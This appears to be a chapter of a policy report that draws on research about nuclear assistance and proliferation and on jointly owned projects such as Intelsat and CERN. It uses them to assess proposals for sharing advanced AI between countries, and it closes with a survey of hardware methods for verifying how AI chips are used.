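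According to the dates in Fuhrmann's dissertation, all three successful recipients had also begun seeking a bomb before the help arrived. Pakistan, for example, started its weapons programme in 1972 and first received sensitive help in 1974. The help cannot explain why these countries wanted weapons, but it may explain why they succeeded. This is consistent with Fuhrmann's finding that sensitive help was linked to acquiring weapons but not reliably to starting a programme.

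The International Atomic Energy Agency also gives technical help. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied this aid from 1972 onwards and found a link between weapons and aid for projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production of reactor fuel and what happens to it after use. This suggests that sending help through an international body, even one that also runs inspections, does not make the help safe. But the link may arise partly because governments interested in a bomb have good reason to ask for these projects.

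### Countries that already want a bomb

That possibility, known as the selection problem, affects all these studies. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and that 40% of those start a weapons programme whether or not anyone helps them. The other 80 never start one. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 seek and get civilian help, as do 20 of the other 80. Then 6 of the 35 recipients start weapons programmes (17%), compared with 2 of the 65 countries without help (3%). Help seems to make a programme more than five times as likely, although it has no effect.

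Cautious suppliers can produce the opposite error. Suppose they turn away most of the countries they suspect, so that help goes to only 5 of the 20 countries that want a bomb and to 40 of the 80 that don't. Suppose also that help doubles the chance that a country wanting a bomb starts a programme, from 40% to 80%. Then 4 of the 45 recipients start one (9%), compared with 6 of the 55 other countries (11%), so help appears to make a programme slightly less likely.

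The first error seems more likely than the second in the studies of agreements and sensitive help. Fuhrmann's dissertation finds that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, and countries that had formally renounced weapons were less likely to. In a separate study of suppliers' motives, Fuhrmann finds that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier may want a bomb because of that enemy.

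Both researchers tried to correct for this. Kroenig matched recipients with non-recipients that had similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But matching can't account for a government's private wish for a bomb, because nobody has measured it.

Fuhrmann replaced each country's actual number of agreements with the number predicted from its other characteristics, such as the size of its economy and its need for energy. The predicted number was still linked to seeking weapons. This rules out selection only if some of those characteristics affect how much help a country gets without affecting its desire for a bomb. The price of oil might meet that condition, but being a rival of a superpower, which Fuhrmann also used to predict agreements, almost certainly does not.

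### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Miller reached a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller looked at whether a country had a power reactor in operation or under construction, instead of counting agreements. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such a programme and never sought a bomb. Of the 17 countries that sought one after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity, only five had started an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina already had a reactor running, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a weapon.

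Critics can still point to Miller's raw yearly rates. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes in 0.51% of years, compared with 0.20% for other countries. Counting only working reactors reverses the order, with 0.17% for countries that had them and 0.25% for the rest. Both comparisons are based on just 15 new weapons programmes, four of which began in countries with a reactor running or under construction. Of those four, Iran is a doubtful case, because it had suspended work on its reactor during its war with Iraq, when its weapons programme began.

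Countries with nuclear power also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller ran nine statistical models, some of which controlled for wealth and industry or for politics and security. Energy programmes were associated with fewer new weapons programmes in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically significant at the usual level in any of the nine. When Miller used the broader definition of an energy programme and controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme. Having enough industry multiplied the odds by seven.

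With so few cases, the models could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller acknowledges this but argues that a strong link should have produced large positive estimates, even if uncertain, whereas most were small and negative.

Energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired them, compared with three of the eight without one. But the result is sensitive to how a single country is classified. Counting North Korea, which began work on a power reactor and then stopped, as having a programme changes the success rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%.

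Selection might also hide a danger if suppliers refused reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them. Miller found attempts to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors, but only the Libyan attempt succeeded, and both countries had already begun weapons programmes. There is therefore little sign that refusals were common enough to explain the result.

### How help can weaken a weapons programme

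Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, objects to the assumption that a recipient gains whatever a supplier gives. Much of the skill in nuclear engineering comes from practice, and suppliers often cannot or do not pass it on. Help can also give the recipient's scientists foreign training and colleagues, so that they can leave for better jobs or stay and argue with their government. A leader who wants them to spend years on a secret weapon that other countries condemn will find them harder to control.

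Hymans tests this argument on Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries when there were few controls on how it was used. If civilian help reliably led to weapons, Yugoslavia should have been a strong candidate. Instead, its scientists' foreign ties made them less loyal to the regime and more likely to protest or emigrate, which hastened the nuclear programme's collapse.

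One country's case is not enough to show how often this happens. A government that kept its scientists at home might avoid much of the problem, but it would learn less from its suppliers.

Hymans's view has some statistical support. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek, using models similar to Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's, found no support for either of their claims. In some of Bleek's models, countries that received civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that a factor missing from the models explained it. A missing factor could also explain the positive results that Fuhrmann and Kroenig found.

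### Counting agreements and counting reactors

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller measure different kinds of sharing, and the same country can look very different in each of their studies.

| Country | Agreements by 2000 (Fuhrmann) | Sensitive help (Kroenig) | Power reactor built or begun (Miller) | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 122 | Yes | Yes | Never sought |
| Argentina | 92 | No | Yes | Sought, not acquired |
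| Luxembourg | 63 | No | No | Never sought |
| India | 39 | No | Yes | Acquired |
| Egypt | 29 | Yes | No | Sought, not acquired |

More than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which sought nuclear weapons at some point. These five countries can strengthen the link between peaceful nuclear help and weapons in a study of agreements, if they signed before they sought weapons. They weaken it in Miller's study, because they sought weapons without an energy programme.

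Both findings can therefore be right. Training and research equipment may make a bomb easier to build without giving outsiders much influence over the recipient, since a government loses little if a supplier cancels a research agreement. A power station also brings knowledge, but it is much more conspicuous, and a country that depends on it for electricity has a lot to lose. Miller argues that these political effects roughly cancel out the technical advantage.

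### Visibility and dependence

Miller tested the first of these effects, visibility, with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The United States underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments of countries with an energy programme and in 52% of assessments of countries without one. In 1983, for example, the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead enriched uranium in secret and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

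But American assessments were hardly more accurate when a country had a nuclear energy programme. They were overestimates in 48% of those cases, against 15% for other countries. A tendency to overestimate helps a supplier that wants to catch every cheat, but it is less useful for calming a race, because overestimates can also speed one up, as in the American missile build-up after Khrushchev's boasts. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since governments choose which documents to release.

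The second effect is that nuclear power can make a country dependent on foreign fuel suppliers. Most power reactors use enriched uranium fuel. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power stations, but only twelve made enriched uranium into fuel rods. A supplier could therefore threaten the electricity supply of a country that sought a bomb. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with a nuclear energy programme was pursuing weapons, compared with 9% for countries without one.

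Taiwan shows how much this could matter. In 1977, when Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them. Nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Washington was also threatening to withdraw its protection and aid.

Sweden became dependent more gradually. It designed its civilian programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used heavy water that the United States supplied under an agreement for peaceful use. Swedish officials then concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States kept the price of this fuel low, partly to steer countries towards reactors that were harder to use for weapons and came with American inspections. The arrangement gave Sweden cheaper power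 and made a bomb harder to build, which was one of several reasons Sweden gave up the idea.

These cases suggest that the kind of help a supplier gives, and how visible and dependent it leaves the recipient, matter more than whether the supplier helps at all. By this reasoning, hosted access to an AI model resembles imported reactor fuel. Training know-how and published models are closer to a plant for extracting plutonium, because the recipient can keep using them after relations break down.

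Leverage works only if the supplier is willing to use it and the recipient has no other supplier. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the penalties when other interests became more important, and both countries built weapons. By 2017, American companies had won export orders for only 4 of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Miller thinks the United States could still apply financial and military pressure, but its threat to cut off reactor supplies had become much weaker.

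Rivals are also less likely than friends to accept dependence. Miller's main examples of restraint through dependence are Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, all allies or friends of the United States, and Miller calls them relatively easy cases for the argument. Even an ally could avoid dependence if it planned ahead. When France designed its first power reactors, officials chose a type that could make plutonium for weapons without foreign supplies.

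## Jointly owned infrastructure, from Intelsat to proposed AI projects

A country that relies on a foreign supplier may worry less about losing access if it owns part of the supplier and has a vote on its decisions. Several proposals would apply this idea to AI, and most draw on either CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Both were established and lasted for decades, whereas the Baruch Plan's proposal for joint ownership of atomic plants was never carried out.

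### Intelsat

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The United States was behind in the race overall but ahead in communications satellites, so the satellite system seemed likely to bring a quick victory.

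Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes two other motives. The US government wanted to be the first to bring satellite links to developing countries, both to spread American culture there and to keep those countries from turning communist. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries.

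In August 1962, Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set up a satellite communications system with other nations. Two years later, the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members contributed capital and paid for the capacity they used. In return, they received satellite service, a share of the earnings, free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology.

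Each Intelsat member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. It could therefore block any proposal, but to pass fourteen important kinds of decision it also needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the total vote. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

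Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had accepted from the start that its control would weaken. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat. Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. The United States also lost much of its reason for supporting Intelsat when the Cold War ended, and the members privatised it in 2001.

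Intelsat served its members well but did not reconcile the two superpowers. The United States had built it partly to beat the Soviet Union, and American officials kept the first negotiations out of the United Nations because they feared the Soviet government would delay them. Although the agreements promised a single system open to all states, the Soviet Union proposed its own network, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in the early 1970s. Intersputnik stayed small, but this is weak evidence that Intelsat discouraged Soviet competition, because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic and the country had little need for an international network.

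The behaviour of the European members is more informative. These American allies had a vote, a share of the earnings and free access to the technology, but still built their own system once they could. They had first considered threatening to build a rival system, and negotiated to join Intelsat when they realised that they lacked the technology. They then acquired it. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, Europe had its own launcher by 1979, and a European regional network was operating by the early 1980s.

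Intelsat also avoided the hardest problem in sharing AI, because its members could share a civilian network without giving one another much military help. Armed forces set up separate satellite systems for secret communications, and American export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them. Forethought acknowledges that AI will matter far more to armed forces than satellite communications did, and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies.

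### Six designs for AI

CERN, founded in 1954, gives its members the use of particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, more than twenty states fund CERN, and each has one vote in a council that decides by simple majority. Members share equipment, expertise and the results of basic research, none of which gives one member much military advantage over another. Politics has still affected CERN, whose council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

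Two plans for AI use CERN's name. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes that companies and countries merge their most advanced work into a single civilian project. They would first build highly secure data centres, then pool their safety research, and only then jointly build AI well beyond human ability and distribute it around the world. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in 2025, is mainly a plan for Europe to catch up with the United States. The project would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

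*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries that cannot build their own. It is modeled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

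MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A group of countries led by the United States would hire one or more existing companies to build artificial general intelligence, under rules adapted from Intelsat's. MacAskill calls the plan a best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

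| Design | Members | Votes | Who may use the models | Treatment of outsiders | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Governments and companies, perhaps excluding states likely to use AI for war | Left open | Members, perhaps in return for accepting rules on AI | No access | Left open |
| **Brundage's CERN for AI** | The United States and allies first; eventually all countries | Left open, with wider consent for larger decisions | Eventually everyone, with tighter limits on stronger models | Intelligence agencies watch for rival projects | Security tests, protection for whistleblowers, removal of leaders |
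| **European CERN for AI** | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Full members only; a supermajority for strategic decisions | Anyone at first; licensed firms or hosted users as models become more dangerous | Partial members may join less sensitive work | Suspended votes, reduced access, expulsion |
| **MacAskill's project** | Nine founders; other countries, including China, may buy in | United States 52%; two-thirds for major decisions | Members, and outsiders that stop frontier training | Other countries lose all AI-related trade | Shared off-switches and divided control of the weights |
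| **Open global investment** | Anyone who buys shares | Depends on the class of share | Customers, within limits set by the host government | May invest, and may still build their own AI | Legal and physical obstacles to seizure by the host |
| **Joint laboratory** | The United States and China | Left open | Both countries, each with its own version | Left open | Relies on the laboratory staying ahead of any secret project |

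### Control and cheating

MacAskill's proposal follows Intelsat in giving the United States a majority but requiring wider consent for major decisions. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that had stopped training frontier models, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

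The requirement for the founders' separate agreement could be the allies' only protection. Companies could buy shares but not vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two-thirds of the votes but not the founders' separate agreement.

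Bostrom separates profits from control by giving some shares more votes than others. In one illustration, a class A share carries 1 vote and a class C share carries 1,000. If a company issued a million class A shares and a thousand class C shares, each class would have a million votes. A foreign government that bought a fifth of the class A shares would then receive about 20% of the profits but hold only 10% of the votes. Bostrom would let anyone buy class A shares, but might reserve shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.

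Members of a joint project also need protection from the host country. Kissinger feared that a government hosting a shared nuclear plant might expel its foreign partners, and the United States could do the same if it hosted a shared AI project. MacAskill would place half the data centres outside the United States and let the leaders of every founding country switch them off. The founders would also divide the encrypted weights among themselves, so that using the model would require consent from two-thirds of them. These safeguards depend on hardware that members can trust.

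Bostrom relies more on law and self-interest. The company would keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, and wealthy Americans who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. But he expects the American government to keep the power to restrict what the company sells. Foreign shareholders might therefore keep their dividends but lose access to the best models, which is what a worried government would most want to avoid.

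The Centre for Future Generations is more concerned about members that pass on secrets or obstruct the project. Its proposed penalties range from suspending a member's votes to expelling it. The blueprint would also restrict the most sensitive work to small in-house teams and exclude partial members from that work, to limit what an expelled member could take with it.

Brundage also warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the shared project while its own caught up. He suggests that people chosen at random could make some decisions, since they would have no stake beyond wanting humanity to do well.

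### Whether a rival would feel safer

Most of these designs would reassure members much more than rivals. The clearest example is the European plan, whose aims include reducing dependence on foreign technology and keeping sensitive knowledge from geopolitical competitors. This could ease European fears of being cut off by the United States, but it offers nothing to China and would give the United States another competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually makes a race more dangerous.

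Ho and colleagues come closest to stating the security argument for shared provision directly. They suggest that a neutral coalition with powerful AI could make falling behind less serious for a state. They also note that AI strong enough to affect the balance of power would be useful for war, so the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use it that way. Those could easily be the states whose fears drive the race. The Collaborative might still reassure smaller countries that are not trying to lead, and it could offer them access in return for accepting inspections or limits on military AI.

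Under MacAskill's plan, a non-member country that stopped training frontier models could buy access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Most of what China received would be revocable, and the promise would come from states about to gain overwhelming power over it. China could join later, but only the founders would control the off-switches. Even if China bought every share on sale, it would hold about 23% of the votes, and blocking a major decision would take more than a third.

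The plan could also alarm China directly. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. This is Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead, extended to include allies. MacAskill accepts that the project would speed up AI development, and lists racing or conflict with an excluded China as a disadvantage compared with a project led by the United Nations. If Beijing saw nine countries pooling their chips for a training run ten times larger than any other, it would have good reason to fear that they would gain a decisive advantage.

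Bostrom acknowledges that China might well continue its own programme even if it owned a large stake in an American company and trusted the United States to respect its property. He argues only that investment could reduce the urgency or scale of such a programme, and that rivals would have stronger reasons to race against a purely American government project. This is plausible if officials fear missing out on the wealth from AI, but less so if they fear an attack.

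Brundage treats Chinese membership as a question the project cannot postpone for long. If the first stage were open about everything except the secrets that needed protecting, Brundage thinks there is a serious possibility that both China and the United States would take part. Until both joined, the project would absorb discoveries from around the world and release only some of them, which would look much like hoarding to outsiders.

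Goldstein and Salib design their laboratory only for the two main rivals. They reason that because software costs almost nothing to copy, the leader in AI could let the laggard catch up at once by sharing its model, and neither would then have a decisive advantage. A promise alone to share would not be credible, because either country could keep a better model secret. If both governments put their money and best researchers into one laboratory, each could be confident that it had the best AI available. The laboratory would make one basic model and tune a version for each country.

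They recognise that equal models are not enough, because a country with 10,000 times more computing power could run 10,000 times as many copies. The two governments would also have to divide the compute for running models roughly equally. This would probably mean a large transfer from the country with more chips, and each side would have to count the other's chips to verify the division.

The joint laboratory would reassure both rivals only as long as neither had a better project elsewhere. Each country's researchers would take what they learned home with them, an exchange Goldstein and Salib welcome. But a secret national project could then start from the shared frontier and add its own discoveries. If the partnership broke down, the two countries would be almost level, which is the most dangerous position in several models of races. Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids this near-tie by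 keeping the laggard a fixed distance behind, though the laggard still fears being behind. The joint laboratory removes that fear but makes breakout easier, so it needs much better verification than the designs that include only allies.

### Speed, secrecy and political support

MacAskill and Hadshar answer the common objection that an international project would be slow by noting that Intelsat took only two years to get from the American law to the signed agreements. The United States was in a hurry, it negotiated with a small group, and the members left the hardest disagreements for the permanent agreements. MacAskill's proposed treaty would likewise be interim, lasting until five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence or until 2045, whichever came first. The Centre for Future Generations proposes using an existing type of European public-private body. EuroHPC, a body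 of this type that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed.

Intelsat's negotiators moved quickly partly because the Soviet Union was absent and the United States was so far ahead that Europe had little choice. Their speed is therefore less encouraging for a project that would include a rival. MacAskill and Hadshar note that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but that a small group of allies would be easier to assemble. They suggest starting with allies and later offering others a lesser membership. But by then the founders would have settled the rules, and a rival might already have responded to the project as a threat.

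Joint ownership also raises security concerns. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could stop spies from stealing its models, a problem that hardly arises in particle physics. Brundage thinks governments and companies would need to develop better chips and buildings before pooling anything valuable, because the largest AI data centres are currently not very secure and the secure ones are small. The project could also divide its technical secrets among different teams to limit what any one defector could take, though Brundage concedes that dividing them too much might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

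Several proposals address whether powerful states and companies would take part. MacAskill argues that the United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips while keeping control of most decisions. Its allies would have more leverage than they did over satellites, because advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. That leverage could also make negotiations slower than Intelsat's, since allies may hold out for better terms.

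Brundage proposes that participants commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Participants could also sign a contract under which nobody has to contribute until enough others have signed. The gradual approach resembles Jervis's advice to divide a large exchange into small ones, and it would work for rivals as well as allies if each could check the other's contribution.

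Bostrom's main defence of open investment is that it needs the least change. Companies already exist, investors can pay for them, and courts have long experience of protecting shareholders. A new treaty organisation would need large sums from governments and would threaten the leading companies. Bostrom also observes that a joint project would not stop competitors without a separate agreement to end other frontier projects, and governments willing to sign one might also be willing to rely on a company in which they held shares. But he allows that some states might give up their own programmes for a joint public project but not for an American company.

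Goldstein and Salib say little about how the two governments could reach agreement. They argue that the alternatives are worse, because racing risks war and disarmament would mean giving up AI's benefits to medicine, science and the economy. That may be a reason for both governments to want a joint laboratory, but it does not explain how either could trust the other enough to begin one.

### What Europe has adopted

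The European plan has had the most official support. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a research council that would pool Europe's resources for AI as CERN does for physics. *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, described how far behind Europe was in computing power. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, mostly from older generations, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

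In 2026 the European Union began to act on the computing part of the plan. On 30 July it opened a call for seven "gigafactories", very large facilities for training AI, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Juijn and colleagues had recommended one to five computing centres serving a single hub of researchers, so seven would spread the machines more widely. The call for proposals is only a first step, and it does not create the plan's central research institution, membership tiers, staged release of models or rules for expelling members.

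CERN itself has a narrower plan for AI, which is to use it for physics research. Constantin (2026), in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, reports that CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent in October to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions. They disclosed no budget. The project has little to do with the fears that drive a race between states.

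### Sharing defences instead

Drexler proposes that rivals share and verify defences, but not the means of attack. *Coercive Cooperation* illustrates the idea with payoffs for two great powers. If both seek only to defend themselves, each receives 95. If one dominates the other, the winner receives 100 and the loser −100. If both try to dominate, either could end up with 100 or −100. A state with probability p of winning that contest has an expected payoff of 200p − 100, so it should prefer mutual security unless it is more than 97.5% sure of winning.

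Drexler believes that well-informed states would choose mutual security if they were confident in each other. He thinks they fail to consider it because they assume that reliable defence is technically impossible. However, confidence would not be enough with these payoffs, because a state certain that its rival would stay on the defensive could still gain 5 by dominating it. If the two are evenly matched, so that a contest is worth 0 to each, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

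The defences themselves would have to change the game, by making an attempt at domination likely to fail. Suppose, to extend Drexler's example, that a one-sided attempt succeeds with probability q and leaves both states with 0 if it fails. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival will also hold back with a probability above q ÷ 0.95. This threshold is about 53% if half of such attempts would succeed, and about 11% if a tenth would. Even imperfect defences could therefore greatly reduce how confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back.

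The weak point is whether anyone can build them. Drexler makes the fuller case in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, which argues that people wrongly compare attack and defence as if each side had similar amounts of both. If AI mass-produced defensive systems while inspections kept offensive forces small, defence would not have to be better than attack weapon for weapon. Drexler expects AI to help design inspections that protect a country's other secrets.

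This shifts much of the burden from defence to verification, because a hidden offensive force could defeat the arrangement. It also leaves some threats that numbers alone may not stop. As a defence against an engineered pandemic, Drexler gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes to prevent dangerous organisms. He admits that intervention on this scale suggests dystopian possibilities. Two nuclear-armed countries would also have to deploy their missile defences in step, because if one could stop missiles before the other could, the second would lose its ability to retaliate.

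If such defences worked, they would reassure a rival more directly than a vote or a share of the profits, because they would limit what an enemy could do to it. But Drexler expects governments to keep competing until mounting risks force them to change course, and asks them only to prepare plans in the meantime. The proposal is therefore a way to end a race late, and would do little to slow it before then.

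Drexler also suggests that one power could press a reluctant rival to accept mutual security, and could treat a refusal as a sign of hostile intent if the rival understood that the defences would work. It would be hard to judge whether the rival understood this. The rival might refuse because it doubted the technology or the inspections, and the first power could mistake this caution for aggression and arm faster.

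## Technical work on verification and on access that cannot be withdrawn

Drexler's shared defences, a joint laboratory and a technology-for-restraint bargain would all require rivals to check on each other. Each side would have to open its data centres enough to prove it was keeping its promises, without giving an enemy useful secrets. Engineers are working on hardware that could confirm how a country uses its AI chips while revealing little else. The same hardware might let a supplier give a recipient permanent, irrevocable access to a model without letting the recipient copy it.

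### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating but not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. In their model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspections reveal too much, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

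Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. Inspections deter it only if they have more than a 40% chance of catching it. More thorough inspections also expose more secrets. Suppose using those secrets would be worth 20 to the inspecting state if its inspections were certain to catch cheating, and proportionately less otherwise. If keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the inspecting state, it will do so only while its chance of catching cheating is 50% or less. A chance between 40% and 50% therefore deters cheating and leaves the inspecting state willing to keep the agreement. Each row of the table below adds a change to the row before it.

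| Situation | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Highest chance at which the inspecting state keeps the deal | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| The secrets are worth 30 | 40% | 33% | No |
| A race is more dangerous, so getting caught costs 30 and the agreement is worth 20 | 25% | 67% | Yes |
| Unnoticed cheating brings a decisive advantage worth 90 | 75% | 67% | No |

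Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in three periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were never sure the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory. Leaders may have used fear of spying as an excuse to refuse deals they disliked anyway, but the kinds of weapons they did agree to limit fit the theory.

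*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and are used throughout a country. The problem is worse for these technologies because inspectors have to look more closely and therefore see more secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, without restricting AI itself.

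Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about one that covers only superintelligence. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which rivals can see from space and a government could keep separate from its military's computers. They also argue that a race would be so dangerous that states would accept the exposure of some secrets to avoid it. The third row of the table illustrates this reply, and the fourth shows how it could fail if a government thinks it could control superintelligence and values winning more than it fears the danger.

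### What inspectors could check in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring and control by how close they are to use. Methods that rely on records, electricity meters or visits are mostly usable now. A treaty between rivals would most need methods that prove what a chip has computed, but most of these lack working prototypes.

| What inspectors check | Method | How a cheat might show | State in 2026 |
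|---|---|---|---|
| Chip locations | Timed signals between chips and known servers | A late or missing reply | Possible with existing chips; not yet compulsory |
| Data-centre power use | Satellite images and electricity records | Cooling equipment or a power load too large for the declared use | Usable now for large sites |
| Large training runs | Patterns of power use and network traffic; repeating part of a declared run | Training on chips declared for other work; a result that nobody can reproduce | Pattern detection works if users cooperate; repeating runs is still at the research stage |
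| What a model is used for | Signed records from a secure area of the chip; records of a cluster's traffic | A program or traffic that does not match the declaration | Works on single chips; research for large clusters |

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Unless smugglers extract the key, they can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

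The United States is interested in location checks mainly as a way to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill. The act would require a way to track chips through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips themselves. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that a congressman said Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had privately told him it could meet them. A system designed to keep chips out of China helps the United States to hoard them. China would have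 little reason to trust the same signals as part of an agreement unless it could check the servers and chips for itself.

Satellites can find large data centres but not small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a site's size by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would give the same computing power. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

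Sales records help to fill this gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Investigators could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government hid it.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. A stronger method would have developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and record a short code computed from each copy. An inspector could later repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training and check whether it produces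 the next saved copy. Ansari considers this method unready because researchers have not yet designed a version that is both secure and efficient.

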